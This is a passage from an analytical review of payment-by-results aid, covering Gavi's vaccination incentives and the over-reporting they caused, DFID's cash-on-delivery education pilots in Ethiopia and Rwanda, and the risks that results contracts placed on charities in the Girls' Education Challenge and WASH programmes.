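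This is good evidence that officials were not adding large numbers of invented DTP3 doses in those years. It is weaker evidence about the early years of the scheme, because Dolan and MacNeil did not measure how the gaps changed when payments began. A clinic that invents a child's whole record, or a ministry that uses a low population figure, would also inflate reported coverage for every vaccine together. The payments probably raised reported coverage above actual coverage, but nobody has established how much of the excess was deliberate.

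### Whether Gavi's support raised vaccination

Over-reporting would matter less if the scheme had also led countries to vaccinate many more children. Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2015) tested Gavi's effect in *The Impact of Gavi on Vaccination Rates*, using its eligibility rule. In its first phase, Gavi supported countries whose national income had been at most $1,000 a head in 1998, so Bolivia, at $1,010, did not qualify. Countries just above and just below the line should be otherwise similar, so a jump in vaccination at the line would be evidence that Gavi's support worked. For diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, the jump was almost exactly zero. The vaccine cost only about $0.10 a child in 2001, and many governments were already buying it, so Gavi's supplies partly replaced their own purchases.

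Clist cites this study as showing that Gavi's incentives did not cause the improvement in vaccination rates, but the evidence does not establish this. Dykstra and colleagues estimated the effect of Gavi's support as a whole, and most of that money bought vaccines. Their estimate also applies only to countries near the threshold, which were the richest recipients and needed help least.

Jaupart, Dipple and Dercon (2019), in *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?*, criticize the threshold method for this reason and because it leaves too few countries to detect an effect. They compared 51 countries that were always eligible with 37 somewhat richer ones that never were, before and after Gavi's creation. By their estimate, eligibility raised coverage of the same vaccine by 12 percentage points, or about 7 when they controlled for schooling, urbanization and political rights. They include the poorest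 countries, where an effect is most likely, but assume that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They also rely on figures from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF, the UN children's fund. These agencies correct governments' reports but may not remove all of the inflation. Both studies could be right about the countries they cover. Neither isolates the effect of the $20 payment, so it is quite possible that free vaccines helped and the incentive did not.

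Gavi had closed the $20 scheme by 2014. Fan and McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, welcomed its plans to check data more carefully. Gavi's board had already decided in 2011 to attach performance payments to its grants for health systems. A country with coverage below 90% earned money for additional children who received DTP3 or the measles vaccine. A country above 90% earned a fixed sum for staying there, and another if enough of its districts also had high coverage.

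The new payments mostly went to countries that were already doing well. In a 2016 paper that Clist quotes, Gavi concluded that they had "largely served as a reward" to countries above 90% for maintaining their coverage. Tanzania started at 91% and qualified for $4 million over three years. It still qualified when its measles coverage fell from 99% to 90% in 2016. The first $800,000, for work done in 2014, arrived in December 2017 and went to a charity, the Clinton Health Access Initiative, mainly for warehouses. A payment this late and indirect can hardly have influenced many decisions in 2014, although Tanzanian officials told the 2018 reviewers that the scheme motivated them. One said that districts had improved their reporting to qualify.

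Conditions for the incentive were more favourable in Laos, which started below 90%. Laos earned $2.3 million between 2014 and 2016 as its reported coverage rose, and officials spent the money on lagging districts. Then a polio outbreak diverted staff, coverage fell from 89% to 82%, and Laos earned nothing in 2017. People interviewed there for the review asked for more independent checks because they worried that districts might over-report.

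Duke University carried out the 2018 review, and Gavi planned to use it in redesigning its support from 2019. In October 2018, a member of Gavi's evaluation advisory committee (2018) asked how to get accurate data from countries that feared the consequences of reporting problems. Gavi's deputy chief executive replied that the organization was working with countries on the importance of accurate reports.

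Official vaccination figures had become less reliable in the meantime. *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism*, a Center for Global Development paper, examined the corrections that WHO and UNICEF make to governments' figures. In 1999 the errors in poor countries' reports roughly cancelled out. By 2017, WHO and UNICEF were cutting low-income countries' figures by six percentage points on average. The $20 scheme had ended by then, so it cannot explain all of this. The cause is unknown, and WHO and UNICEF may simply have become stricter.

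### How verification works and what it costs

A donor that does not trust a report can hire someone to check it. The checker usually starts by comparing the registers at a sample of clinics with the totals those clinics sent to the district. This catches addition mistakes and inflated totals, but not false entries in the registers themselves. To find invented patients, the checker has to take names from the register and visit the families, which is called a back-check. If one entry in ten is false, a checker who traces 20 names has about an 88% chance of finding at least one false entry, compared with 41% for a checker who traces five.

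Gavi had checks of this kind while it was paying $20 a child. *Performance Based Reward for Immunization* examined nine countries that had two successive data audits between 2002 and 2005, covering 421 health units. The quality of reporting improved between the audits, which suggests that inspection and advice can improve record-keeping, although there was no comparison group. National totals could still be far too high, as Lim and colleagues found, because an audit can confirm that a clinic's records agree with each other without establishing how many children in the country are vaccinated.

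Donors also have to back checks with penalties. Suppose a scheme pays clinics $20 per child, and one clinic adds 100 invented children to gain $2,000. If a checker visits one clinic in ten, always detects the fraud and only withholds the false $2,000, the clinic still gains $1,800 on average. To make the fraud unprofitable, the donor would have to fine those it catches more than $18,000. A small clinic could not pay that, and the fine would be unfair if the error was innocent, as the registers in Sierra Leone suggest many are. The World Bank's *Sifting through data to detect deliberate misreporting in pay-for-performance schemes* points out that deliberate misreporting is difficult to deal with because it depends on intentions that researchers cannot observe. Punishing every discrepancy also increases the risk for honest recipients.

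Household surveys avoid the clinics' records, but they are an expensive way to set a payment. A survey with a simple random sample of 400 children can measure coverage of about 70% to within 4 or 5 points. But Gavi was paying for changes, and an increase from 70% to 74% between two such surveys would have a margin of error of about 6 points, so the true change might be zero. To measure the change to within one point, each survey would need more than 15,000 children. Many countries run large surveys only every three to five years. A donor can use them to discover that a group of countries has over-reported, as Lim and colleagues did, but not to calculate what each country should receive every year.

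Supporters of payment by results expected verification to cost less than tracking inputs and to leave countries with better data. Clist considers this naive. He found that most checks were stand-alone exercises to justify a payment, and that donors and recipients often regarded them as a substantial cost with few other benefits. Where donors relied on a country's ordinary statistics instead, their quality declined. Fan and McQueston are more optimistic and cite experience from the World Bank's Health Results Innovation Trust Fund as a sign that independent checks in health schemes are not overly expensive. Both views are plausible, because checking a few registers costs much less than surveying thousands of households but also misses more.

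Even a perfect check establishes only whether the count is true. A back-check can confirm that a child received an injection, but not that the clinic had kept the vaccine cold enough to work. DFID based its payments to Rwanda on an English test for teachers that was not comparable from year to year, and its payments to Ethiopia on an exam pass rate that rose when officials changed how they calculated it.

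### Why evaluations found so little gaming

Clist's review of eight projects that DFID funded at least in part suggests that gaming is less common than Gavi's experience might imply. Most of the evaluations looked for gaming or cherry-picking, and they generally found no problem. Clist concludes that, despite widespread fears, there had been little documented evidence of perverse incentives. If false reporting on Gavi's scale were normal, at least a few of the other evaluators would probably have noticed it.

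But much of this evidence concerns problems other than false reporting. In Zimbabwe, evaluators checked whether clinics neglected services that earned no payment. In Nepal, they checked whether training providers avoided disadvantaged people. Neither check would reveal false reports, such as invented patients. In the Girls' Education Challenge, staff told researchers that the payments created perverse incentives but that their own projects had not responded to them, though Clist notes that few recipients would admit to doing so.

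Many of the evaluators also lacked the means to detect false reports. Gavi's over-reporting came to light because household surveys provided a separate measure of vaccination that did not determine payments to governments. In most of the projects Clist reviewed, the measure that determined payment was the only record of success, so there was nothing to compare it with. The charities running the Girls' Education Challenge projects commissioned their own evaluations, which varied in quality. Dijkstra also found that quantitative studies in the wider literature on payment by results usually did not use independently verified data or examine whether recipients had manipulated the results. Studies that did report on unintended effects often found at least one.

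The selection of projects is another reason for doubt. Clist acknowledges that the review will tend to miss the worst cases, because it could only cover projects that lasted long enough to be evaluated. For example, it could not include a malaria control programme in Tanzania that DFID ended "following suspicion of fraud", because the cancellation left no robust evidence to review. Suspicion does not prove that fraud occurred, and one programme is weak evidence of how often it does.

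Recipients may also have had little reason to cheat. In the Girls' Education Challenge, about 10% of the money depended on results. The charities took that seriously, but it gave them much less incentive to cheat than a contract that pays nothing until the results arrive. Even when payment depended entirely on results, the amounts seem to have been too small relative to several governments' budgets to change what they did. The lack of detected gaming is therefore somewhat reassuring about modest incentives, but much less so about the stronger ones that advocates of payment by results wanted.

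## Cash on delivery: the education pilots in Ethiopia and Rwanda

Cash on delivery aid is meant to provide one of the stronger incentives, since a recipient government earns nothing until it delivers. DFID tried versions of the idea in Ethiopia and Rwanda from 2012. It paid Ethiopia's government for pupils who took or passed the national exam at the end of grade 10, and Rwanda's for pupils who took national exams and teachers who reached a certain level of English. DFID paid the two governments £21 million for three years of results. Evaluators found no clear sign in either country that the offer of money had improved the results.

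### The proposal

Birdsall, Mahgoub and Savedoff (2010) argue in *Cash on Delivery*, a brief for the Center for Global Development, that donors of ordinary aid finance and monitor inputs because they answer to taxpayers at home and inputs are easier to track than outcomes. As a result, they write, donors end up "buying things instead of buying development", and recipient governments answer to donors rather than to their own citizens.

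Besides the fixed price per unit and the free choice of method, the contract they propose covers only one outcome and lets the government spend the money it earns however it likes. A third party collects new data to check the reported progress. The contract, the results and the payments are all public. The money comes on top of existing aid, which continues as before.

Birdsall and colleagues' worked example is primary schooling. The donor pays for each "assessed completer", a pupil in the last year of primary school who takes an approved test. It pays $20 for each one up to the number of pupils enrolled in a base year, and $200 for each one above that number. If 100,000 pupils were enrolled in the base year and 110,000 now take the test, the government earns $2 million for the first 100,000 and another $2 million for the other 10,000. The baseline stays fixed, so a government that keeps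 the number at 110,000 earns $4 million again the next year. Scores do not affect the payment, because Birdsall and colleagues feared that schools would misreport them. But the government has to publish the scores so that citizens can judge the schools.

Birdsall and colleagues expect the money to give a whole government, not just its education ministry, a reason to remove obstacles such as bad roads. But their main argument is that cash on delivery would restructure accountability among donors, recipient governments and the citizens of both. The Center for Global Development's *Revised preface* to the book-length version adds that it would encourage governments to build the institutions that lasting public services need. A study of exam numbers can test the incentive but reveals little about these other benefits.

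### What DFID offered

DFID signed its agreement with Ethiopia in February 2012 and offered up to £10 million a year. According to *Evaluation of the Pilot Project of Results-Based Aid in the Education Sector* (Tobin, Allsop and colleagues, 2015), DFID paid £50 for each additional boy who sat the exam and £85 for each additional girl, or £75 and £100 in the four poorest and most remote regions. It paid the same amounts again for each additional pupil who passed. Two years of lower secondary school cost about £50 a pupil, so DFID thought the payments were high enough to change behaviour.

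DFID compared each of Ethiopia's 11 regions with its own figures from the year before, with separate figures for boys and girls who sat the exam and for those who passed it. This made 44 baselines, which changed every year. DFID paid for every increase and deducted nothing for a decrease. A contractor, Coffey International Development, verified the numbers by checking the marking system and comparing national results with records at a sample of schools.

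The Rwandan agreement followed in October 2012, with a ceiling of £9 million over three years. Clist was the lead quantitative researcher on its evaluation, *Evaluation of Results-Based Aid in Rwandan Education* (Clist, Whitty and colleagues, 2015). For each province, the contract compared the numbers of boys and girls sitting exams at the end of primary, lower secondary and upper secondary school with a fixed 2011 baseline. DFID paid £50 for each additional sitter at the primary and upper secondary levels and £100 at the lower secondary level. It paid these rates only the first time a group improved on 2011 and £10 a head after that, and again it ignored decreases. It also promised £50 for each additional teacher who reached an intermediate level of English, because Rwanda had recently switched from French to English as its teaching language.

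The Rwandan baseline was fairly reliable. The official exam list matched school records perfectly at 83 of 100 schools, according to HEART's *Assignment Report* (2013), the verifiers' account of the first check.

| Pupils counted | 2011 (baseline) | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Change, 2011–14 | DFID paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, grade 10 sitters | 563,335 | 519,816 | 556,781 | 661,551 | +17% | £15.6m for sitters and passers together |
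| Ethiopia, grade 10 passers | 374,675 | 349,487 | 386,530 | 402,685 | +7% | (included above) |
| Rwanda, primary sitters | 154,954 | 166,153 | 163,094 | 157,123 | +1% | £0.78m |
| Rwanda, lower secondary sitters | 77,420 | 80,590 | 93,732 | 86,091 | +11% | £1.93m |
| Rwanda, upper secondary sitters | 46,558 | 50,302 | 53,791 | 69,283 | +49% | £1.55m |

With another £1.18 million for teachers' English, Rwanda earned £5.44 million of the possible £9 million.

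### Paying for what would have happened anyway

In 2012 the number of Ethiopian pupils who sat the exam fell by more than 43,000, but DFID still paid £0.9 million because it used a rolling baseline, which compares each year with the year before. Suppose 1,000 boys in a region sit the exam in the baseline year, and then 1,100, 1,000 and 1,100 in the next three years. At £50 for each additional boy, the donor pays £5,000 in the first year, nothing in the second and another £5,000 in the third. It has paid for 200 additional boys, although only 100 more sit the exam than in the baseline year. If the donor had deducted the second year's fall, it would have paid £5,000 in total.

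Dividing the country into many groups makes this worse. If one region gains 100 sitters and another loses 100, the donor pays £5,000 even though the national total hasn't changed. Ordinary fluctuation is enough to trigger payments. If a group averages 10,000 sitters with no trend and varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 300, the donor will pay for an average of about 170 "additional" sitters a year.

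Something like this happened in Oromiya, Ethiopia's largest region, where the number of sitters rose by 5,112, from 211,325 in 2011 to 216,437 in 2014. But the number had dropped to 178,161 in 2012, and DFID paid for at least 38,276 additional sitters as it recovered. Across the country, sitters and passers together were only 5,301 above their 2011 total by the end of the second year, and DFID had paid £6.6 million, or £1,238 for each additional one. A large increase in 2014 brought the figure down to £123.

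Rwanda's fixed baseline dealt with fluctuation better. With the numbers in the example, its tariff would have paid £5,000 the first time and £1,000 the second. But a fixed baseline makes the choice of year more important. Few pupils sat the primary exam in 2011, the baseline year, and Clist, Whitty and colleagues calculate that the first primary payment would have been 40% lower with a 2010 baseline. The first payments rewarded results for 2012, although the two governments did not sign the agreement until October of that year.

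A donor that measured the net increase perfectly would still pay for pupils who were going to sit the exam anyway. In Ethiopia, most of the change in the number of pupils sitting the exam came from the size of the year group, since grade 10 enrolment dropped in 2012 and then recovered. The country also had over 50% more secondary schools in 2014 than in 2011. Tobin and colleagues recalculated the payments with baselines that allowed for past trends or for enrolment, and found that DFID would have paid between £2 million and £11 million less. For instance, a baseline that followed the size of the grade 10 population would have reduced the payment from £15.6 million to £4.7 million.

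The evaluators had suggested a different baseline, but DFID preferred the previous year's figure because it was simple, public and needed no forecasts for 44 groups. These are advantages in a contract that citizens are supposed to understand. But DFID's business case had identified a high risk of paying for results that would have happened anyway, and claimed that the moving baseline would reduce this risk, though Tobin and colleagues could not see why it would.

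### Looking for an effect

To find out whether the money had made a difference, Tobin and colleagues had to estimate what would have happened without it. They had no untreated region to use as a comparison because the Ethiopian government had wanted every region in the scheme. Instead, they projected the pre-pilot trend in the number of exam sitters, adjusted it for the size of each year group, and used non-government schools, which could not earn rewards, as a comparison group.

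None of the differences between actual and predicted sitters was statistically significant. Nationally, there were about 13% more boys and 7% fewer girls than predicted in 2014. The margins of error were so wide that the data were just compatible with an effect on boys as large as 28%, so the study could not rule out a useful effect. Tobin and colleagues estimate that about 300 extra sitters would have covered the cost of verification, but their model could not have detected so small an increase.

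The comparison with non-government schools is also questionable. When the evaluators used a simpler version of it to analyze passes, they found that 40% fewer girls passed in 2014 than expected, a highly significant difference. They dismissed this result because a reward for passing could hardly make fewer girls pass. That is sensible, but it also means that results at the two kinds of school could diverge widely for reasons unrelated to the pilot.

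The better reason to doubt that the scheme had much effect is that many head teachers had not heard of it. The ministry finished its guidelines in August 2012 but did not share them with the regions for another year, by which time pupils had taken two of the three exams. Even after the third exam, only about half of the head teachers the verifiers interviewed knew about the pilot. The evaluators had planned to visit 33 schools in the final year but stopped after nine because there was so little to see.

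The money was also late. The first rewards reached the regions between May and August 2014, when pupils were taking or had already finished the third exam. By then the ministry had changed the formula so that every region would get something. It distributed half of the money according to improvement and half according to the total number of pupils who sat and passed the exam, which roughly halved a region's reward for doing better. Somali region had earned almost £1.1 million in the first two years but received about £640,000. Benishangul-Gumuz earned nothing in the third year, because its numbers fell, but received more than £50,000.

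DFID had expected officials to spend existing money on schools first, in the hope of earning a reward. But Ethiopia's budget rules strongly discourage spending without an approved and funded budget, and most regional education offices had no spare money or feared that nobody would repay them. Only Gambella used other funds in advance. The ministry and the other regions instead saw the scheme as a grant based on past results, which they could invest to earn the next grant. The sums were small compared with the $550 million that several donors were putting into another education programme from 2014 to 2018.

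In Rwanda, Clist, Whitty and colleagues modelled trends in each district and found that when the number of exam sitters differed significantly from the expected number, it was as likely to be lower as higher. The most impressive figure, the 49% rise in upper secondary sitters, reflected an unusually large group of pupils who started secondary school in 2009, when the government introduced nine years of free basic education, which covered lower secondary school. They reached the final exam in 2014. About 95% of them moved up into the last year, at the low end of the usual range of 95% to 99%, so they were no more likely than earlier pupils to stay on. Every official the evaluators interviewed about the increase attributed it to free schooling.

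The government had thus caused the increase three years before it signed the contract, and it was better able than DFID to predict it. DFID paid £2.3 million for improvement in primary and upper secondary exams, and Clist, Whitty and colleagues are confident that all of this improvement would have happened without the scheme.

### Paying on a bad measure

Ethiopia's examiners graded the exam on a curve, so a better baseline would not have helped with the payments for passing it. In each subject, a pupil within one standard deviation of the national average received a C, worth two points. A pupil between one and two standard deviations above the average received a B, and anyone higher received an A. To pass, a pupil needed an average of two points across seven subjects.

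Suppose teaching improves everywhere and every pupil answers ten more questions correctly. The national average also rises by ten, so each pupil is as far from it as before and the same pupils pass. A donor that pays for additional passers would pay nothing for this improvement. The only dependable way to produce more passers is to have more pupils sit the exam, and DFID was already paying for that. About two-thirds of pupils passed, so DFID paid about £83 on average for an extra boy in an ordinary region, £50 for sitting the exam and £33 for his chance of passing.

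The pass rate rose from 66.5% in 2011 to 69.4% in 2013, then fell to 60.9% in 2014. The examiners wrote new questions every year without calibrating their difficulty, so nobody can tell whether pupils had learned more in 2013 or less in 2014. Tobin and colleagues estimate that the higher pass rate added £1.2 million to the payment for 2013. A much larger jump, from 43% to 62%, followed a change in the pass rules in 2010, but this was before the baseline year and did not affect what DFID paid.

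The Center for Global Development had urged Ethiopia in 2012 to use the pilot to introduce a better exam. The contract made this harder, because if the ministry had replaced the exam, DFID would have had no baseline for passers in the first year and could not have calculated a reward.

Rwanda's payment for English had a different fault, because the test and the preparation for it changed between 2012 and 2014. In 2012 the British Council tested a sample of 557 teachers and found 3.2% at the required level or above. In 2014 it found 49%, and DFID paid £1,178,100 for 23,562 teachers at £50 each. The 2014 test was a version designed for teachers, with more familiar vocabulary and situations. The teachers had three hours of training immediately beforehand, including a practice exam. The organizers also did more to calm them, because some teachers in 2012 had worried about the consequences of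 a bad result.

The British Council expected each of these changes to make the test more accurate and to raise the scores. Clist, Whitty and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to know whether teachers' English improved. Nobody had cheated; DFID included the changes in its instructions for the second test because officials and donors considered the first unfair and wanted results they could use to plan training. This was reasonable for a diagnostic test, but a donor that pays for improvement needs to use the same test both times, even if it is mediocre.

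The required level was also low. HEART recommended it for calculating payments but warned that this did not make it adequate for teaching in English. According to people from donor agencies, at least one senior official nevertheless took the 2014 result to mean that the job was done.

### The students who came back

The strongest candidate for gaming is the rise in the number of pupils sitting Rwanda's lower secondary exam, from 80,590 in 2012 to 93,732 in 2013. The size of the year group could fully explain the later increase at upper secondary level, but not this one. DFID paid £1.48 million for the 2013 results. The evaluators spent two years looking for the cause of the rise. National officials could not explain it, and most had not noticed it.

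People in the districts offered as an explanation a 2013 directive from the Rwanda Education Board, the agency in charge of exams, that barred anyone without a lower secondary certificate from sitting the final secondary exam. Some students, mostly from private schools, had skipped the lower secondary exam and were already in higher grades, so they came back to take it. Interviewees raised this unprompted in eight of the nine district-level interviews.

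The number of students who came back is uncertain. One district official remembered more than 80, and one school principal remembered five. If every district had 80, the total would be 2,400, and if every school had five, it would be 7,605. At £100 each, these students would account for 16% or 51% of the year's payment for lower secondary sitters. Each estimate extrapolates from one person's recollection, so they show only that the effect could have been large. The number of sitters fell again in 2014, which would be expected if most of the students without certificates had taken the exam by then.

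Clist, Whitty and colleagues did not count this as a success for the scheme, for two reasons. They found no evidence that the payments had prompted the directive, which repeated an existing rule. These students had also finished lower secondary school years earlier, so they added to the measure without adding to the number of children who completed that stage. Issuing the directive for the money would therefore have been gaming. The evaluators thought this unlikely, partly because officials seemed surprised by the increase, but could not rule it out. The verifiers had correctly confirmed that the students sat the exam, but they could not help with this question because their method did not identify sitters from another year group.

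Another possible cause of the increase was the effort by schools and local officials to prevent pupils from dropping out. The evaluators gave the scheme a little credit for this, because senior officials sometimes mentioned the DFID money when they urged the districts on. But only two of the nine district and sector officials interviewed in the final year knew anything about the scheme, so it can have affected few pupils in this way.

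In Ethiopia, Tobin and colleagues looked for cheating, exam manipulation and schools that concentrated on pupils near the pass mark, and found none. This was a weak test, because schools that had not heard of the reward had no reason to cheat for it. The verifiers also could not have detected teachers helping pupils during the exam, though Ethiopia already guarded against this by bringing in invigilators from other schools.

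### How far the pilots tested the idea

DFID accepted every recommendation in both evaluations. Its *Response to Evaluation Report* on Ethiopia says the department ended the pilot after a fourth year. It also points out that a lack of evidence that the scheme caused the results does not mean there were no results. On Rwanda, DFID conceded that the results would have happened anyway. It suggested that the payments were too small relative to the education budget and that the government was already committed to the same goals. DFID did not plan to use results-based aid again in its current education programme there.

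DFID also maintained that verification in Rwanda was robust and that it had made all payments on evidence of results. This is fair for the exam sitters but wrong for the £1.18 million for English, and DFID acknowledged in the same response that the two tests were not comparable.

Supporters of cash on delivery can reply that neither pilot was true cash on delivery. The Center for Global Development's *Outcome-Based Aid* describes the Ethiopian scheme only as "inspired by" the model. Ethiopia had two paid measures and Rwanda had four, where the proposal had one. The paid period was three years at first, while the Center regards five as the minimum. With a rolling baseline, a government is also paid only once for a lasting improvement, whereas the original design would pay for it every year. Supporters can also argue that a government can hardly respond to an incentive if its schools do not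 know about it.

This reply has some force, especially for Ethiopia, but it does not explain everything that went wrong. Both pilots paid per unit, verified the results independently and let the government choose its methods. The proposal itself included payment for sitting an exam, whatever the score, and carried the risk of paying for a rise that was already under way. At $200 a year for each upper secondary exam-taker above the 2011 number, Rwanda would have earned about $6.7 million in three years, mostly because of a decision it made in 2009.

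The hands-off approach also caused problems. The Ethiopian pilot largely stalled after a DFID adviser left the education ministry, and DFID did not prompt the ministry because that would have broken the hands-off rule it was testing. Relations did not improve as the proposal had promised, and discussions between DFID and the ministry were mostly about how much money there was and how to divide it. In Rwanda, the payments went to the finance ministry, which budgeted for the maximum payment every year and left the education ministry to absorb the shortfall. Officials at the education board had expected the money to come back to their own programmes.

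One piece of evidence supports the Center's broader argument. The Rwandan government had insisted on including English, against DFID's wishes, and the 2012 test showed that teachers' English was even weaker than many people had assumed. Clist, Whitty and colleagues found that this made government policy much more urgent, and that senior officials used the agreement to keep English on the agenda when other priorities threatened to displace it. Most of the urgency seems to have come from the test result and the knowledge that there would be another test, so an independent test without payment might have achieved much the same.

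## Financial risk and caution among recipients

The payments DFID offered Ethiopia and Rwanda were small compared with those governments' budgets. Charities and contractors usually have smaller reserves. Under a results contract they pay for staff and materials first and collect the money later, and a drought or a closed border can cost them the payment even if they worked well. In the principal-agent model, the donor has to pay a premium for this risk. In practice the risk has also affected who bids for contracts, whom they serve and whether they try anything new.

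### Why the same contract costs some recipients more

Suppose a donor offers £10 million for a result that a recipient has a 50% chance of achieving. A risk-neutral organization, which cares only about the average payoff, would value the offer at £5 million, and a cautious one would value it at less. Economists often represent caution by assuming that each doubling of an organization's funds is worth the same to it. Under this assumption, the offer is worth about £4.9 million to an organization with £100 million in reserve, but only about £2.9 million to one with £2 million.

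This is *risk aversion*, a dislike of uncertain income. Donors have less reason for it because they sign many contracts. If DFID made the same offer to 37 organizations whose outcomes were independent, it would expect to pay £185 million and would usually pay between about £125 million and £245 million, while each recipient would get either £10 million or nothing. In slides from January 2014, DFID described payment by results as "transferring risk for delivery", but a large donor can usually bear that risk more cheaply than the recipient.

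*Loss aversion* is the tendency to feel a shortfall from an expected sum more strongly than an equal gain. A donor could promise a charity £9 million plus a £1 million bonus for meeting a target, or £10 million minus a £1 million penalty for missing it. The charity receives the same amounts either way, so risk aversion alone gives it no reason to prefer either contract. But a charity that has budgeted for £10 million may do more to avoid the penalty than it would to earn the bonus.

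A *cash-flow limit* can stop even an organization that is certain to succeed. A charity that spends £200,000 a month and waits 18 months for payment needs £3.6 million. With only £1 million, it runs out after five months. A loan would cover the gap but increase the risk, because the charity would still owe the money if the project failed.

### The Girls' Education Challenge

DFID's largest experiment with charities was the first phase of the Girls' Education Challenge, a £355 million fund that ran from 2012 to 2017 and aimed to improve the education of up to a million marginalized girls. It supported 37 projects, with grants of up to £30 million for tested designs and up to £2 million for novel ones. Where payment depended on learning or attendance, the share at stake was often about 10%. Griffiths, Rose and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the Girls’ Education Challenge Phase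 II*, report that 23 projects had payment by results, but that test results could both raise and lower the payment in only 15, the number Clist counted.

Each charity hired an outside evaluator to test girls in reading and mathematics at the start, middle and end of the project, usually alongside a comparison group. The standard target was an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations over that group, enough to move an average girl from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. Projects could also choose to be paid on attendance, but most dropped this measure because the data were hard to collect.

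Chance also affects the results of such tests. If an evaluator tests 400 girls in each group, a project that achieves exactly 0.2 has about a one in six chance of a measured result below 0.13. The real uncertainty would be greater, because girls at the same school tend to have similar scores.

The fund opened before anyone had worked out these terms. DFID called for the larger proposals ten working days after hiring a company to manage the fund. *GEC Process Review Report* (Griffiths, Craft and colleagues, 2016) found that applicants for the larger grants had to accept payment by results without knowing how DFID would measure them. Applicants for the smaller grants could choose, but they felt pressure to include payment by results because DFID had listed it as a criterion for innovation. Many mistook it for payment on milestones, and some agreed to risk their whole budget. Many opted out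 once they understood the cost of the testing and the amount they could lose. One opted out because it doubted that its data were reliable enough to prove its results.

Holden and Patch (2017) used accounts from staff in local projects and head offices to examine how the charities reacted. Clist quotes their paper, *The experience of Payment by Results (PbR) on the Girls' Education Challenge (GEC) programme*, at length. Staff broadly welcomed the focus on learning and its rigorous measurement, which some organizations regarded as a "step change". They also believed that DFID would withhold the money if they missed their targets.

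Head offices worried about the penalty more than local offices did, as one would expect, since a head office is responsible for the charity's reserves. One respondent called the penalty a "sword hanging over our heads". Project staff said they were already strongly motivated to help the girls and that the payment had not changed their motivation. They saw an incentive to favour short-term results, and some felt pressure from headquarters to act on it.

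Holden and Patch concluded that payment by results had not encouraged innovation and had more likely made organizations cautious. Their evidence is testimony from charities, which have an interest in easier payment terms. Staff at the company managing the fund gave this conclusion some support, telling Griffiths, Craft and colleagues that projects had chosen safer designs to protect their payments. But most of the projects said that payment by results had not changed their designs.

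Both accounts could be partly true, since the details arrived after many projects had settled their plans. Some had spent too much time on a design to start again, and others wanted to avoid the contract amendment that a significant change required. Of the few that did respond, some lowered the number of girls they expected to reach, and one added a component because its original design would not have met both the reading and the mathematics targets. Some projects said that with earlier guidance they would have picked girls whose scores were easier to raise.

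The projects with payment by results also made no more changes along the way than those without it. This is evidence that the payments did not increase innovation as promised, though it does not show that they reduced it. Holden and Patch heard that the process for changing budgets and milestones was slow and cumbersome. DFID had made charities responsible for the results while keeping much of its usual control over how they worked.

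### Why the later phase dropped the penalty

The second phase of the Challenge, which ran from 2017 to 2024 with a further £500 million, moved in stages away from payment by results. DFID first removed the penalty for missing a target and kept only a bonus for projects that did particularly well. According to the 2025 evaluation by Griffiths and colleagues, officials and the fund's managers had concluded that the penalty could do more harm than good, especially to smaller organizations. In high-risk places, the fund paid for outputs instead of outcomes.

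The bonus kept some reward for success without threatening the money a charity had budgeted for. If the guaranteed payment covered a project's costs, it also dealt with loss aversion and much of the cash-flow problem. But a project with little chance of a bonus then had no financial reason to improve.

Leave No Girl Behind, a new part of the fund, did not use payment by results. From 2018 it supported girls who were out of school, including young mothers and girls with disabilities. Helping these girls costs more per head, and their test scores can be harder to raise, so a charity paid a standard rate for learning has a reason to choose other girls. Griffiths and colleagues concluded that the fund's first phase had led some projects to favour girls who were easier to reach. The aid watchdog had made a similar criticism in 2016.

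The FCDO ended payment by results in the rest of the fund in 2021, only partly as a judgement on the method. Covid-19 had also closed schools and made the tests impractical, and the government was cutting the aid budget. One official credited the change with encouraging innovation and work with more marginalized girls. Families in Leave No Girl Behind were about 6% poorer on average than those in the other part of the second phase, but the new fund's rules required projects to seek out marginalized girls, so the payment terms alone cannot explain the difference.

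### Who can afford to bid

Some organizations respond to the risk by not bidding. According to *Outcome based payment schemes* (2015), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, providers may not bid if the payment is too low, while taxpayers may pay too much if it is too high. The right payment depends on the bidder's costs, including the cost of carrying risk, which may differ greatly between two bidders who would do identical work.

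Chinfatt and Carson (2017), in *Supplier Access to Pre-finance in Payment by Results Contracts*, surveyed 31 organizations that had delivered or overseen DFID Payment by Results contracts and interviewed ten suppliers, experts and lenders. Nearly all the organizations had used their own unrestricted reserves to pay for the work. About a third had taken commercial loans. Most of the borrowers were private companies, which are more likely to have assets or a financial record that satisfies a bank. Small organizations and charities had the fewest options.

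Even organizations that could finance a contract from their reserves could not then spend that money on better accounting systems or an emergency. Chinfatt and Carson also cite a National Audit Office finding that smaller organizations withdrew from results contracts because they could not finance the work in advance.

However, survey respondents ranked difficult working locations and the donor's requirements as bigger barriers than finance. The survey may understate the financial problem, because nearly everyone in the sample had taken part in a results contract. An organization that could not raise the money at all would probably not have been asked.

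Chinfatt and Carson cite several sources, including Bond's study of British charities, that warn against holding organizations responsible for events they do not control, particularly in fragile states. Bond reported higher costs and less innovation, but it also noted that charities had to monitor their work more closely when their income depended on it.

An impact bond can shift financial risk from the provider to an investor. *World's First Development Impact Bond for Education* (Slobig, 2017) describes a three-year bond for Educate Girls, a charity in India. An investor supplied the working capital at the start and took on the financial risk, which it was better placed to bear because it had other holdings. After two years, the charity had reached nearly 88% of its enrolment target.

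### DFID's water and sanitation contracts

DFID put far more money at stake in the WASH Results Programme, which funded water, sanitation and hygiene work. The first round ran from 2014 to 2018 and aimed to reach 4.5 million people in 11 countries. Its three suppliers were the Dutch organization SNV, a consortium led by Oxfam and another led by Plan International. Each had a contract worth about £20 million to £25 million. DFID paid them nothing in advance and paid only for verified results.

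e-Pact's *Monitoring, Verification, and Evaluation Component of the WASH Results Programme* (2019), an evaluation for DFID, found that the suppliers met the great majority of their targets and exceeded many. They had planned to exceed them as insurance. Suppose a supplier is paid only if 90 villages stop open defecation, and each village it works in has a 90% chance of doing so. If it works in 100 villages, it has a 58% chance of being paid. If it works in 110, the chance is above 99%. The work in the extra ten villages is the price of near certainty, provided that one flood does not ruin several villages at once.

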